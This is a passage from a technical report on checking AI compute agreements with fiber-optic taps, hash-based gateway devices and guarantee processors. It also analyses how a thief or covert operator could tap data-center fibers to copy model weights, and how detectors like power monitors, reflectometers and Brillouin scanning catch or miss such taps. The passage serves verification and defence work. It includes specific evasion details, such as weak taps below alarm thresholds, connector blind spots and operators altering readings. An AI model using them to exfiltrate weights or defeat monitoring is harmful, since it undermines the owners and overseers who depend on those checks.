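A tap on a fiber does not capture NVLink traffic on copper or data in the accelerator's memory, and it cannot stop a forbidden job. It also cannot detect a cable that bypasses it, so Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the tap cabling and everyone who enters. These limits support the case for the guarantee processor, because a sealed accelerator with its own guarantee processor could produce evidence in a building with much less supervision.

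### What a splitter costs the live link

If a splitter diverts a fraction f of the light to the monitor, the ideal losses are

live link: 10 × log₁₀(1 / (1 − f)) dB

monitor: 10 × log₁₀(1 / f) dB.

A 90/10 splitter weakens the live signal by 0.46 dB and gives the monitor a signal 10 dB weaker than the original. A 95/5 splitter weakens the live signal by only 0.22 dB, but the monitor's signal is 13 dB weaker than the original. Real splitters lose a little more. Cankaya allows 0.2 dB for this excess loss and 0.1 dB for the two splices that join the splitter to the fiber, so a 90/10 tap reduces the live signal by about 0.76 dB in total.

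Whether a link can tolerate this loss depends on how much its budget allows. One common type of link, 400GBASE-DR4, carries 400 gigabits per second over four fibers in each direction and reaches up to 500 meters. The Ethernet standard allows it 3 dB of loss between transmitter and receiver. A cable that runs through two patch panels has four connectors, while a direct cable has two. The table uses Cankaya's figures for connectors and fiber.

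| | Four connectors | Two connectors |
|---|---|---|
| Loss allowed by the standard | 3.00 dB | 3.00 dB |
| Connectors, 0.35 dB each | 1.40 dB | 0.70 dB |
| 500 meters of fiber, 0.4 dB per kilometer | 0.20 dB | 0.20 dB |
| Margin without a tap | 1.40 dB | 2.10 dB |
| Margin with a 90/10 tap | 0.64 dB | 1.34 dB |
| Margin with a 95/5 tap | 0.88 dB | 1.58 dB |

Cankaya classes a remaining margin of at least 1.5 dB as feasible, 0.5 to 1.5 dB as marginal, and anything less as infeasible. By that scale, only the 95/5 tap on a direct cable is feasible, and the other three combinations of tap and cabling are marginal. In his written summary, however, he calls both ratios feasible with either type of cabling on single-mode links, the narrow-core kind that DR4 uses. Shorter cables add little margin, because even 500 meters of fiber loses only 0.2 dB.

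Small changes in the parts can decide whether a tap is feasible. If the connectors reflect more light than the standard's best case assumes, the budget falls to 2.7 dB, and a 90/10 tap with four connectors leaves only 0.34 dB. Low-loss single-mode connectors from the cabling manufacturer Siemon, specified at a maximum of 0.30 dB each, would recover 0.2 dB across four connectors. But Siemon's 70/30 splitter can reduce the live link's signal by up to 2.10 dB, which is 0.55 dB more than the ideal figure. A 90/10 splitter with the same excess loss would leave 0.39 dB in the four-connector example, which is infeasible on Cankaya's scale.

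Siemon's 70/30 splitter would exceed the four-connector budget by 0.7 dB. Neox Networks' *Understanding Network TAPs vs SPAN Visibility* lists 70/30, 60/40 and 50/50 as the common ratios, so a Verifier could not use just any standard product. But some splitters divert less light from the link, and the product page for Neox Networks' *PacketRaven Network TAP* lists ratios up to 90/10. It also lists passive taps for speeds up to 400 gigabits per second.

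A tap that fits the nominal loss budget could still make a large network less reliable. Cankaya cites measurements by John and colleagues in which the weakest links of one module type received less than −8 dBm. Taps would weaken every link, and some of the weakest would then fail. He expects even 0.5 dB of extra loss to raise the failure rate measurably, so he prefers 95/5 splitters where the monitor can work with 5% of the light. A pilot should count short interruptions as well as permanent failures, since either can disrupt a training job.

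### Whether the monitor can read its share

A pluggable DR4 module typically sends 0 to +3 dBm per lane, so a 90/10 splitter delivers about −10 to −7 dBm to the monitor. The next table compares that power with the weakest PAM4 signal that each of three receivers can read, using figures that Cankaya collected. A negative margin means the signal is too weak.

| Receiver | Symbols per second | Weakest readable signal | Margin at −10 dBm | Margin at −7 dBm |
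|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory receiver with an ordinary photodiode | 56 billion | −9.7 dBm | −0.3 dB | +2.7 dB |
| Commercial module with an avalanche photodiode | 53 billion | −12.1 dBm | +2.1 dB | +5.1 dB |
| Laboratory receiver with an ordinary photodiode | 112 billion | −4.8 dBm | −5.2 dB | −2.2 dB |

At about 56 billion symbols per second, the common speed today, an ordinary photodiode is enough only if the transmitter is strong. An avalanche photodiode, which multiplies the current inside the detector, is a safer choice. Any splitter loss beyond the ideal would slightly reduce all these margins.

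At 112 billion symbols per second, the tapped signal is too weak even with the strongest transmitter. To bring it up to −4.8 dBm, the splitter would have to divert 17 percent of the light from a +3 dBm transmitter, or 33 percent from a 0 dBm transmitter. The live link would then lose 1.1 to 2.0 dB, including splices and excess loss. If the faster link also has a 3 dB budget and four connectors, the tap would leave a margin of 0.3 dB at best and exceed the budget by 0.6 dB at worst.

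Co-packaged links fall in this difficult range because each lane of a Quantum-X switch carries 200 gigabits per second, or more than 100 billion symbols per second. A practical tap would probably need an optical amplifier in front of the monitor. Cankaya considers the amplifier mandatory at this speed and suggests a fiber amplifier that contains bismuth. But an amplifier adds noise, and he lists the quality of the amplified signal as an open question. A verifier would also need to measure the power leaving the co-packaged engine, since the 0 to +3 dBm range applies to pluggable modules.

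Tapping every data fiber of one Quantum-X switch would require 1,152 splitters, and a monitor on a single fiber would receive only a quarter of its port's outgoing stream.

In the longer term, co-packaging could give taps access to more traffic. Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia's planned NVL576 to use co-packaged optics between its racks, so taps could reach that part of the NVLink traffic if the link budget allowed it. Cankaya, however, describes the NVL576 as a copper system that passive taps could not monitor.

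### Multimode fiber, Google's links and copper

Many short links use multimode fiber, whose core is about 50 micrometers wide, compared with 9 for single-mode fiber. The wider core allows cheaper lasers, but light takes several paths through it, so the symbols blur over distance. One 400-gigabit version reaches only 100 meters. Cankaya finds that these links can tolerate a tap only with a 95/5 splitter and a direct cable. The monitor's signal would then be 13 dB weaker, and no suitable amplifier exists for the 850-nanometer light these links use.

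An owner could use single-mode equipment instead of multimode at one level of the network. Cankaya estimates that this would add about 0.1 percent to the cost of a data center if the owner chose single-mode from the start, and about 1 percent if the owner replaced multimode equipment later. The industry is already moving towards single-mode fiber at higher speeds, so multimode equipment should become less of an obstacle.

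Google's links are harder to tap. They send light of the same wavelength in both directions along a single fiber, so each end needs a circulator, a component that separates the two directions. The circulators and Google's optical circuit switches already use much of the link budget. A Google pod can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, so an entire frontier training run could take place inside one pod without sending its traffic through a tap on the pod's outside links. Neox describes passive taps for Cisco's two-way links, but those links run at only 40 gigabits per second and use a different wavelength in each direction.

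Electrical signals on copper cannot be split passively at these speeds. A monitor would have to receive the signal, correct up to 45 dB of loss and distortion, and send on a fresh copy. Cankaya describes two ways to do this. The maker of the switch chip could add an output that copies a sample of the traffic without delaying the original, or a retimer on the cable could make the copy, though current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds at each hop. Both require a vendor's cooperation and at least a year of preparation before manufacturing, so the outside approach would lose much of its advantage over a guarantee processor.

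### Random samples and the cost of taps

The cost depends mostly on which traffic the verifier wants to monitor. North-south traffic passes between the data center and the outside world, while east-west traffic passes between machines inside it. Cankaya bases the north-south estimate on a unit of 256 GPUs that produces 385,000 tokens per second. At 250 bytes per token, including formatting, the unit sends less than 1 gigabit per second. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 gigabits per second, which Cankaya multiplies by 100 to allow for other traffic.

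At that volume, Cankaya would use 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. This is just under 0.01 percent of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data center. These taps would be active, receiving the data and sending it on, so the optical budget would not limit them. The factor of 100 is a guess, since he had no data on the traffic that real AI data centers exchange with the outside world. The estimate could be far too low for a data center that trains a model jointly with another site, because the two sites would exchange gradients.

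East-west traffic is too large to record in full. The optical network between one 256-GPU unit and the others can carry about 205 terabits per second, or 2.2 million terabytes per day. Cankaya proposes putting a passive splitter on every link and connecting the monitoring fibers to an optical circuit switch that selects one of them at random. A live link loses the same amount of light whether or not its monitor is recording, so the operator can't tell from its own signal when a link is being recorded.

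Suppose the switch picks one of 256 links at random each second, and a hidden job uses one link continuously. By the earlier sampling formula, with p = 1/256, the chance of picking that link at least once reaches 95 percent after 766 tries, or about 13 minutes. After recording some of the hidden traffic, the Verifier still has to recognize that it does not belong to a declared job. Cankaya proposes that the operator label each transfer with the job, layer and training step, so that a checking facility could repeat that part of the calculation and compare the results. Small differences in how GPUs round numbers would prevent an exact hash match, so the tap might have to store the sampled data itself rather than just a hash. That data would be confidential and have to stay inside the monitored building.

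| Traffic | Main assumptions | Estimated share of data center cost |
|---|---|---|
| North-south | 100 times the traffic of the inference service | Under 0.01% |
| East-west, to storage | Links 6 percent busy on average; several units share processors | 0.3–0.5% |
| East-west, between 256-GPU units | 0.01 percent of traffic recorded; one optical switch per unit | About 0.2% |
| East-west, other optical levels | Some multimode equipment replaced | Up to 1.5% |

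The east-west shares are based on a cost of $12 million for a 256-GPU unit, including its portion of the building. None of the estimates covers guards, cameras or other physical security, which the whole approach requires. The 0.2 percent figure is also based on one fiber per 400-gigabit link. That is right for modules that combine four wavelengths, but a DR4 link spreads its data over four fibers in each direction. With four optical switches instead of one, at $10,000 to $15,000 each, the share would rise to about 0.5 percent. Recording only one lane instead would give the Verifier only fragments of the data.

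Supply may be a greater obstacle than price. Cankaya estimates that the accelerators in use worldwide by 2027 would need about 390,000 optical circuit switches, while an industry forecast puts production at somewhat more than 50,000 per year by 2029. He therefore suggests tapping north-south links first, then storage links, and the network between accelerators last.

### The Secure Gateway Device

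Hashes could give the Verifier a record of north-south traffic without revealing its content. A hash is a short number that a public procedure calculates from a larger piece of data. Finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible, so an operator cannot later substitute an innocent record. The Secure Gateway Device that Cankaya and colleagues propose would send the Verifier only hashes.

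The device would sit just inside the point where the data center decrypts incoming traffic. Requests would pass through it on the way to the accelerators, and answers would pass through it on the way out. It would handle outgoing data in four steps:

1. A rewriting stage replaces packet fields that the operator could use for hidden messages and sends the packets on at fixed times. A later section explains what this removes.
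2. A processor that the Verifier trusts hashes the contents of a group of packets.
3. The processor sends the hash towards the Verifier. A splitter gives the Prover a copy, which the Prover compares with a hash of its own stored data.
4. A transmitter that the Prover controls resends the hash on a regular schedule, so that the Verifier's processor cannot hide stolen data in its timing. A second splitter lets that processor check that the Prover did not change the hash.

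The rewriting stage needs random numbers, and either side could hide a message in numbers it chose alone. The Prover and Verifier would therefore each commit to a secret number before seeing the other's, then reveal both and combine them. As long as one side chooses randomly, the other cannot control the result.

At any later time, the Verifier can choose a hash and ask for the data that produced it. The Prover supplies the data to a closed facility, which recomputes the hash and repeats the declared AI calculation. The Verifier learns whether the work matches the declaration but does not receive the data.

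Unlike designs with a typical guarantee processor, this one has no chip that both sides must trust. The Verifier trusts the hashing processor, the Prover trusts its own equipment, and both can inspect the splitters between them.

Cankaya and colleagues also calculate the storage needed in a deliberately wasteful case, where a data center with 100,000 GPUs sends each token in a separate packet and hashes each packet separately. The Verifier would store 200 petabytes of hashes per year, and the Prover would store 1,260 petabytes of data on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1 percent of the data center's cost.

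Hashing each packet separately would weaken secrecy. A language model may have only about 200,000 possible tokens, so the Verifier could hash a standard message for each token and look for matches among the packet hashes. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing 100 packets together. The second option would also reduce the Verifier's storage from 200 petabytes to 2.

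### Experiments since the proposals

The passive-tap network and the Secure Gateway Device exist only on paper, but parts of them have long been used elsewhere. The German stock exchange, for instance, uses 60 programmable devices from the network company Arista to copy and timestamp trading traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small engineering team could build a demonstration of their gateway in a few months.

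The closest published experiment is *Network Traffic Hashing*, in which Amodo Design, a British hardware company, sent artificial traffic at up to 400 gigabits per second to a server with a 32-core AMD processor. Using either of two fast algorithms, AES-GMAC and SipHash, the server kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more but not with packets of 512 bytes or less. A specialized Nvidia network processor reached only about 162 gigabits per second, mainly because it had to move each packet through its memory twice.

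Using a whole server for each link would be impractical in a network with more than 10,000 links. Amodo Design therefore expects some verification plans to need programmable or custom chips, and has left a test of a programmable chip for future work.

The choice of algorithm also creates a problem for the Secure Gateway Device. AES-GMAC and SipHash use a secret key, which the Prover would need to check each hash as it left. But anyone with an AES-GMAC key can construct different data that produces the same hash, so the Prover could falsify its records. The Verifier could withhold each key until the Prover had committed to its stored data, but this would delay the Prover's check. BLAKE3 avoids the problem because it needs no secret key, but it reached full speed only with 9,000-byte packets.

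These tests measured hashing, not the optical tap in front of it. Cankaya still lists passive splitting at 53 to 112 billion symbols per second as an open question, and Amodo Design is investigating it. According to *Fides*, an anonymous open-source project that simulates a tap in software, Amodo rated only four of 17 necessary engineering projects as active. No public report shows a complete system that reads live accelerator traffic through a splitter and checks it against declared work.

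### When encryption hides the traffic

Encryption keeps an outside Verifier from reading the traffic, but according to Cankaya, most frontier AI computing in early 2026 still ran on unencrypted internal networks, including those connecting Google's, Amazon's and AMD's accelerators. A tap on such a network can record the data directly. A tap behind the point of decryption, where the Secure Gateway Device sits, can also read north-south traffic.

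When the operator's own software manages the encryption, the tap can hash the encrypted packets while the Prover keeps the session keys. After the session ends and the keys no longer protect live traffic, the Prover gives the relevant ones to the checking facility, which decrypts the data and compares it with the declaration.

The Prover should not be free to choose the encryption keys. Cankaya and colleagues note that a key could itself carry a hidden message, and suggest generating keys jointly with the Verifier. The Prover should also commit to each key before using it, because a sender can construct a message that passes the AES-GCM check under two different keys. Without that commitment, a dishonest Prover might later disclose the key that decrypts the message to the more innocent text.

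If trusted hardware generates the encryption keys, hides them from the operator and deletes them after use, the operator cannot disclose them later, and the Verifier cannot check the content of the recorded traffic. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode aims for this kind of protection.

Cankaya considers three ways to deal with encryption on the tapped links. The operator could turn it off, which would remove the customer's hardware protection against the operator. The trusted hardware could check compliance itself, but the Verifier would then have to trust the chipmaker. An active tap could also decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, which would add complexity and some delay. His main answer is that the taps could replace part of the protection lost by turning off encryption, because they would record any customer data that a dishonest operator sent out. This would help detect theft but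 not prevent it.

Even without trusted hardware, good security practice conflicts with outside verification, because the Verifier needs the temporary keys that the devices should delete after use. A guarantee processor could keep these keys inside the sealed enclosure and release only the ones that the Verifier requests. In the 1,024-device cluster described earlier, with one new 32-byte key per device per hour, a year's keys would take up only about 290 megabytes. The greater concern is that keeping the keys would bring back the risk that a thief could decrypt old recordings.

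### Combining taps with guarantee processors

An outside tap could also check whether a guarantee processor's records are complete. The processor would sign a hash of each group of encrypted packets leaving the enclosure, and the tap would hash the same packets on the fiber. The Verifier could compare the hashes without decrypting anything. An extra packet on the fiber would suggest that the accelerator had sent data around the interlock or that someone had inserted data between the enclosure and the tap.

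Comparing the tap's record with the guarantee circuit's record would be most useful for an accelerator with co-packaged optics, because outsiders cannot easily confirm that every signal passes through a circuit inside the vendor's package. To hide traffic from both records, an operator would have to defeat the circuit and also interfere with the tap or its cabling. The comparison would not reveal a message hidden inside a packet that the processor had signed.

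Guarantee processors can also cover the activity inside a rack that taps miss, and taps can cover older accelerators that have no guarantee processor, starting with the relatively small volume of data that enters and leaves the building. If an agreement had to begin within months, taps on this north-south traffic would be the more realistic starting point, with guarantee processors added as owners replaced their accelerators.

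## What a hidden fiber tap yields and how it can be detected

A thief could copy traffic with the same kind of splitter that a Verifier uses. The Verifier can choose links with light to spare and tell the operator what loss to expect, but a thief has to collect enough light to read the signal while keeping the loss small enough that nobody investigates.

### How light leaves a fiber

The simplest way to get light out of an intact fiber is to bend it. In a tight bend, some light strikes the boundary of the core too steeply to reflect, so it escapes through the side. Technicians use clip-on devices that work this way to check whether a fiber is in use. The loss depends on the bend, and *Eavesdropper localization for quantum and classical channels via nonlinear scattering* (Popp, Sedlmeir and colleagues, 2023) reports bending fibers to produce losses of 1, 5 and 10 percent (0.04, 0.22 and 0.46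 dB).

In evanescent coupling, a second fiber draws light from the first. The light in a core extends slightly into the surrounding glass, so some of it crosses into another core that is close enough. The first fiber can lose very little of its light or nearly all of it, depending on how close the cores are and how far they run side by side. Researchers often also use the term for taps that bend the fiber.

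A splitter has to be joined into the fiber, which interrupts the link. Computer Weekly's *Fiber optic networks vulnerable to attack* cites an engineer at the fiber maker Corning, who says an operator would notice even a millisecond's interruption. Detection is less certain in an AI cluster, where dirty connectors and other ordinary faults often make links drop and recover. In Data Center Frontier's *AI Clusters and the New Economics of Data Center Optics*, Cisco's Bill Gartner says large customers report that these interruptions can reduce the efficiency of GPU systems by as much as 40 percent.

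An ideal 1 percent splitter adds 0.04 dB of loss to the link. Cankaya's allowances for splices and imperfect splitters would add another 0.3 dB, so a real splitter could cause about eight times as much loss as an ideal one.

Older links could lose much more light and still work. Gross and Bagnall (2003), in *Threats to Fiber-Optic Infrastructures*, told a security conference that taps on sale for under $1,000 caused 3 dB of loss, and that government agencies had taps that caused as little as 0.5 dB. They gave no source for either figure. Their example link had a margin of 8 dB, compared with 1.4 to 2.1 dB for the 400-gigabit links in the previous section. A 3 dB tap would disconnect one of the 400-gigabit links, but a 0.5 dB tap would not.

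Light can also leak between neighboring fibers without any tap. In *Photon level crosstalk between parallel fibers installed in urban area*, Fujiwara, Miki and colleagues (2010) found light from commercial fibers in unused fibers of the same Tokyo cable. In a 700-meter test, the leaks occurred where the cable was bent and reached the second-nearest fiber but not the third. They warn that this could expose information, but their single-photon detectors counted only about 2,000 photons per second. A fast lane sends some 106 billion symbols per second, so a thief could not read its data from such a leak.

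### The Verizon case and other incidents

Papers on fiber tapping often mention an eavesdropping device found on Verizon's network, supposedly used to tap a mutual fund company's line shortly before the company published its quarterly results. The earliest known version of the story is a sentence that Gross and Bagnall attribute to *The Wolf Report* of March 2003, which credits the discovery to unnamed "security forces". OODA Loop quotes the same sentence as documented evidence. Computer Weekly and *ML-based Anomaly Detection in Optical Fiber Monitoring* (Abdelli, Cho and Tropschug, 2022) repeat the story without evidence.

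The incident may have happened, but no known statement from Verizon, the police or a court supports the story. Gross was also a vice president of Opterna, which sold equipment for detecting taps.

Computer Weekly also lists taps on three Deutsche Telekom trunk lines at Frankfurt Airport in 2000, on Dutch and German police networks, and on the networks of drug companies in Britain and France, but says these cases "offered few details".

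Interception with the operator's help is better documented. Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician, told PBS in 2007 that the company regularly diverted the internet traffic in several of its centers to the National Security Agency. His *AT&T Deploys Government Spy Gear on WorldNet Network* (2004), which PBS Frontline later published, describes AT&T's "secret rooms." An operator that cooperates has no reason to report the lost light. This resembles the case in which a state hosts another country's model on sealed hardware and wants to copy the model.

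### What the thief gets

A tap that copies the full signal on an unencrypted link captures all the data sent over it. Model weights cross a link when a server loads a model, and in some training methods parts of them cross at every step. Other links mostly carry activations, the intermediate results that accelerators pass to one another as a model runs. Activations can reveal something about a user's text, but they are not the model itself.

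If a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, they can cross an 800-gigabit-per-second port in 10 seconds. To copy them, a thief needs equipment that can record 100 gigabytes per second. If the thief doesn't know when the transfer will take place, the equipment has to recognize it or record up to 8.6 million gigabytes per day. If 72 GPUs each load an equal part of the model through their own ports, a single port carries only 14 gigabytes, so a storage link that carries the whole model would be a better target.

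If AES-GCM protects the link, the same 10-second recording contains no readable weights. It still shows how much data crossed the link, about a terabyte, and when. By watching for longer, a thief could estimate the size of a model, notice when the company deploys a new one, or measure how long each training step takes. The packets' addresses may also show which machines communicate, because switches need to read them.

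A thief could also store the encrypted data, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive, and try to decrypt it later with a stolen key or by breaking the original key exchange. A large quantum computer could break widely used public-key methods, but no known quantum attack makes it practical to guess a 256-bit AES key, so the thief would need to record the key exchange as well as the data. Newer key exchanges that resist quantum computers would prevent that quantum attack. The model might be obsolete by the time anyone could decrypt the recording, but private data in the traffic could still be sensitive.

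### Why one fiber is often not enough

How much of the stream a single tap collects depends on how the port divides its data.

| How an 800-gigabit port sends its data | Share on one fiber | Part of a 1 TB transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Eight lanes of 100 Gb/s on eight fibers | One eighth | 125 GB |
| Four lanes of 200 Gb/s on four fibers, as in a Quantum-X switch | One quarter | 250 GB |
| All lanes as different colors on one fiber | All | 1 TB |

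The 125 gigabytes in the eight-lane case would be scattered fragments of weights, not a usable eighth of the model such as its first few layers. An Ethernet sender distributes the stream across the lanes ten bits at a time, so even a single 16-bit weight is spread over more than one lane. The sender also scrambles the stream, and to recover each bit, the receiver also needs the scrambled bits 39 and 58 places earlier, which are usually on other lanes.

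Error correction cannot recover the data from a lane the thief fails to tap. Each block has 544 symbols spread evenly across eight lanes, so missing one lane removes 68 symbols. The code can restore at most 30, even if the thief knows exactly where they belong. The thief therefore needs all eight lanes to reconstruct the stream reliably.

Having to tap all eight fibers makes theft harder, but operators should not rely on this for security. The fibers often run together in one cable, so someone who can reach one can probably reach them all. However, tapping all eight would cause eight losses that a monitor could detect.

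Faster signaling also forces the thief to take more light. If the symbol rate doubles and the power stays the same, each symbol contains half as many photons. The receiver also has to respond to a wider range of frequencies, which lets in more electronic noise. With the laboratory receivers in the previous section, a thief would need about 11 percent of the light from a 0 dBm transmitter at 56 billion symbols per second, compared with 33 percent at 112 billion. Taking 33 percent would weaken the signal on the live link by 1.7 dB, which is more than the margin in the four-connector example.

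An optical amplifier would let the thief take less light, although it adds noise. At 1,310 nanometers and 106 billion symbols per second, a 1 percent tap on a 0 dBm beam collects an average of about 620 photons per symbol. With PAM4, neighboring light levels are then up to 410 photons apart, while the number at the brightest level varies randomly by about 35, so the signal is still readable in principle.

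A 0.1 percent tap would collect 62 photons per symbol. The levels would be about 41 photons apart, and the brightest level would vary by 11 photons, which would cause more errors than the code can correct. An eavesdropper on a link this fast cannot keep weakening the tap to escape detection, so a detector that reliably found losses of 1 percent would catch most taps that could read the data.

### Whether a power meter would notice

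Received optical power is the easiest measurement to monitor because the modules already report it. Juniper Networks' *Optical Xcvr Processor* describes software that collects the power of each lane separately, so averaging would not hide a tap on one of eight fibers. However, operators usually use these readings to look for failing equipment. Juniper Networks' *Digital Optical Monitoring* describes software that logs a warning when a reading crosses a set threshold. A drop of 0.04 dB would trigger a warning only if the lane were already almost at the threshold.

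This drop is also tiny compared with the differences between working links. By the DR4 figures in the previous section, working links can receive anywhere from −3 to +3 dBm, a range almost 140 times the loss from a 1 percent tap. The weakest links in Meta's fleet receive even less, under −8 dBm. That figure does not give the fleet's full spread, but it does show that a single power limit for the whole fleet would be useless for finding small taps.

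A better monitor would compare each link with its own history. The monitoring that John and colleagues describe at Meta already checks individual modules for gradual degradation, and it could also check for small, sudden drops. Its success would depend on how steady each link normally is, which the cited Meta figure does not show.

Modules report power in steps of 0.1 microwatts, which is fine enough to show a 1 percent loss. Such a loss changes the reading by 100 steps at 0 dBm and by 16 steps at −8 dBm. It is harder to tell a tap from drift, temperature changes and measurement error. *Optical transceivers for event triggers in the ATLAS phase-I upgrade* (2020), which describes modules for a particle detector at CERN, estimates a systematic error of 6 percent in measurements of transmitter power, about six times the change from a 1 percent tap. However, an error that stays constant would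 cancel out when a monitor compares readings over time.

Co-packaged switches might make such comparisons easier. If one of Nvidia's shared lasers fades, all four lanes it supplies should weaken, whereas a tap on one fiber would weaken only one lane. This method would not distinguish a tap from a dirty connector, and nobody appears to have published a test of it on these switches.

### Reflectometers and machine learning

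A power meter at the end of a link cannot show where the light was lost. An optical time-domain reflectometer (OTDR) sends short pulses into the fiber and records the faint light the glass scatters back. Light from farther away returns later, so the instrument can plot loss against distance. A 10-nanosecond pulse covers about 2 meters of fiber, and because the light travels out and back, the instrument can distinguish features about 1 meter apart.

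Abdelli and colleagues tested whether machine learning could recognize taps in these plots. They built a fiber network with four splitters, used a clip-on coupler to bend the fiber by different amounts, and added cut fibers, dirty connectors and bad splices. They averaged between 62 and 65,000 reflectometer records for each plot. A neural network then learned to reproduce plots of the normal fiber, using 47,904 traces for training and testing. The system reported a fault when the neural network reproduced a new plot poorly.

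At the best threshold, the system found 95.7 percent of all faults, and 96.8 percent of the faults it reported were real. A second network, which used 61,849 faulty traces, identified the type of fault and classified physical attacks correctly more than 98 percent of the time. It sometimes confused taps with bad splices in noisy measurements, and its accuracy fell sharply at signal-to-noise ratios below 2 dB. The longer journal version, *Machine Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Optical Fiber Monitoring* (Abdelli, Cho and colleagues, 2022), reports an average location error of 0.19 meters.

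These results are good for the faults tested, but they don't establish that the system can find a 1 percent tap. Abdelli and colleagues describe their taps by how sharply the fiber was bent, and sharp bends can cause losses much larger than 1 percent. They also used light at 1,650 nanometers, which escapes from bends more easily than the 1,310-nanometer light used on many data-center links. The longer wavelength makes a bend easier to find, but it doesn't do the same for a splitter.

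False alarms would be a serious problem in a large network. If a detector wrongly flagged one healthy fiber in a thousand, technicians would have to inspect about 250 fibers after each scan of the 249,000 data fibers in Lambda's plan.

### The Brillouin experiment

Popp and colleagues used stimulated Brillouin scattering, a more sensitive method. Two laser beams with slightly different frequencies enter the fiber from opposite ends. If the difference matches the frequency of a natural vibration of the glass, about 10.8 gigahertz in ordinary fiber, the beams create a sound wave that transfers energy from one beam to the other. The matching frequency depends on the glass, its temperature and any strain on it.

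To examine one place at a time, Popp and colleagues varied the frequency of both beams in step. The difference then stayed constant only at certain points, and only there could the sound wave build up. The length of fiber examined at each point is

Δz = Δν × v / (2π × f × Δf),

where Δν is the width of the resonance (27 megahertz), v is the speed of light in the fiber, f is how often the frequency variation repeats (699,000 times per second) and Δf is its range (47 gigahertz). This gives about 3 centimeters. The points were v / 2f, or 146 meters, apart, so a shorter fiber contained at most one at a time. By changing f slightly, the team could move that point along the fiber.

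They tested the method on fibers about a meter long. It located bends that lost 1, 5 and 10 percent of the light, and a commercial splitter that diverted 1 percent. The bends weakened the interaction between the beams, while the splitter shifted the resonance frequency. They repeated the tests with a commercial reflectometer that used 2-nanosecond pulses. Even after averaging ten measurements, it showed no clear sign of the bends or of splitters that diverted up to 10 percent.

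The reflectometer's failure suggests that an ordinary reflectometer would not detect a carefully placed tap on a short link. This does not contradict the results of Abdelli and colleagues, who averaged up to 65,000 records, used machine learning and may have tested much stronger taps.

### Theoretical limits

Adhikari and Nötzel (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Eavesdropper Detection in Optical Fiber via Stimulated Brillouin Scattering*, calculated how weak a tap this kind of measurement could detect. In simplified notation, the smallest detectable share of diverted light is

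ρ ≈ 2 × √( ln(1/p) / (k × E × g) ),

where p is the acceptable chance of missing the tap, k is the number of test pulses and E is the number of photons in each. The factor g combines fiber losses, noise and the strength of the Brillouin response. To find a tap half as strong, the defender needs four times as many pulses, so the thief can record for four times as long before discovery.

The number of pulses needed also depends on the detector. In the paper's numerical example, counting photons achieved 60 to 80 percent of the best possible detection rate per pulse. Heterodyne detection, an established method that mixes the returning light with a reference beam, achieved 35 to 40 percent, so it would need about two and a half to three times as many pulses as the ideal detector.

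On a short link, practical problems constrain tap detection far more than the physical limit does. If g is close to 1, detecting a 1 percent tap with a one-in-a-million chance of missing it takes about 550,000 photons, which a 1-milliwatt beam delivers in less than a tenth of a nanosecond. But the formula holds only if the defender knows exactly how the untapped fiber behaves. In a data center, someone may have touched a connector or warmed the cable since the last measurement, and collecting more photons does not remove that uncertainty.

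A follow-up by the same researchers, *Quantum Information-Theoretic Analysis of Optical Fiber Sensing via Stimulated Brillouin Scattering* (Adhikari and Nötzel, 2026), partly addresses calibration. It proposes making a rough estimate and then adjusting the detector, with a correction for errors in the first step. The analysis uses realistic values for ordinary fiber but, like the earlier paper, is theoretical.

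### Other methods under development

Some researchers look for taps by monitoring the light's polarization, the direction in which its electric field oscillates. Bending or touching a fiber changes this direction, but so do vibration and temperature. *Variational Autoencoder Domain Adaptation for Cross-System Generalization in ML-Based SOP Monitoring* (2026) is about adapting a detector of this kind from one optical system to another. If every link needed its own adaptation, the method would be hard to use across hundreds of thousands of fibers.

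Operators of long-distance networks can estimate the power along a fiber from the signal at the receiver. One experiment cited by *Optical Network Digital Twin* (2026) did this over 302 kilometers with a resolution of tens of meters, but an entire data-hall link may be only tens of meters long. The method also requires receivers that measure the phase of the light, which PAM4 receivers do not.

A special fiber could make bends easier to detect. *Multichannel Hybrid Quantum Cryptography for Submarine Optical Communications* (2025) proposes a core that can carry light in several patterns. The sender would use only one pattern. Bending the fiber to tap it would shift some of the light into another pattern, which a detector at the far end could measure. The proposal is based on a model, and a data center would have to replace its fibers to use it.

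### Short links with many connectors

The Brillouin method suits short links in some ways. Its 146-meter spacing is longer than many links inside a data hall, and its 3-centimeter resolution could separate a tap from a connector some distance away. Popp and colleagues could clearly see the connectors in their tests, but their fibers were short and undisturbed, without the patch panels, moving air and frequent repairs of a working cluster.

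Reflectometers have more trouble with connectors, because a strong reflection from a connector can briefly overwhelm the detector and hide anything just beyond that connector. On a 30-meter link with two patch panels, these blind spots could cover much of the fiber, and a thief could place the tap in one of them. Google's links would be even harder to check, because their optical circuit switches and circulators add reflections, as *Mission Apollo* (2022) explains.

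Brillouin scanning would also be slow. If an instrument examined one 3-centimeter position per second, scanning a 30-meter fiber would take about 17 minutes, 100 times as long as the theft in the 1-terabyte example. Scanning every fiber in Lambda's plan would take one instrument almost eight years, or 100 instruments about a month. A thief who removed the tap between scans would escape detection.

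The instrument also needs access to both ends of the fiber. With pluggable modules, a technician can disconnect the fiber and attach the instrument. In a co-packaged device, the fiber may end inside the enclosure. Designers could build in a permanent connection for the test beams, but it would use some of the link's limited optical power budget. A power meter is therefore more realistic for continuous monitoring, and operators could reserve detailed scans for links with unexplained losses.

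### Which adversary each detector stops

These detectors are most useful against an outside thief, because the operator also wants to find the tap. If the operator is the adversary, it can ignore an alarm, alter the readings or disconnect the instrument.

Readings from photodiodes wired to the guarantee processors would be harder to falsify. With a photodiode inside each enclosure, the processors could sign measurements of the light leaving one enclosure and arriving at the other. But the operator could install the tap before the first measurement, so that the normal reading already included the loss, or add an amplifier to replace the missing light. The table assumes that the operator controls everything except the photodiodes inside the enclosures.

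| Detector | Outside thief | Operator acting covertly | Operator acting openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's power readings | May reveal a large or sudden loss; unlikely to reveal a 1 percent tap | No protection, since the operator can alter the readings | No protection |
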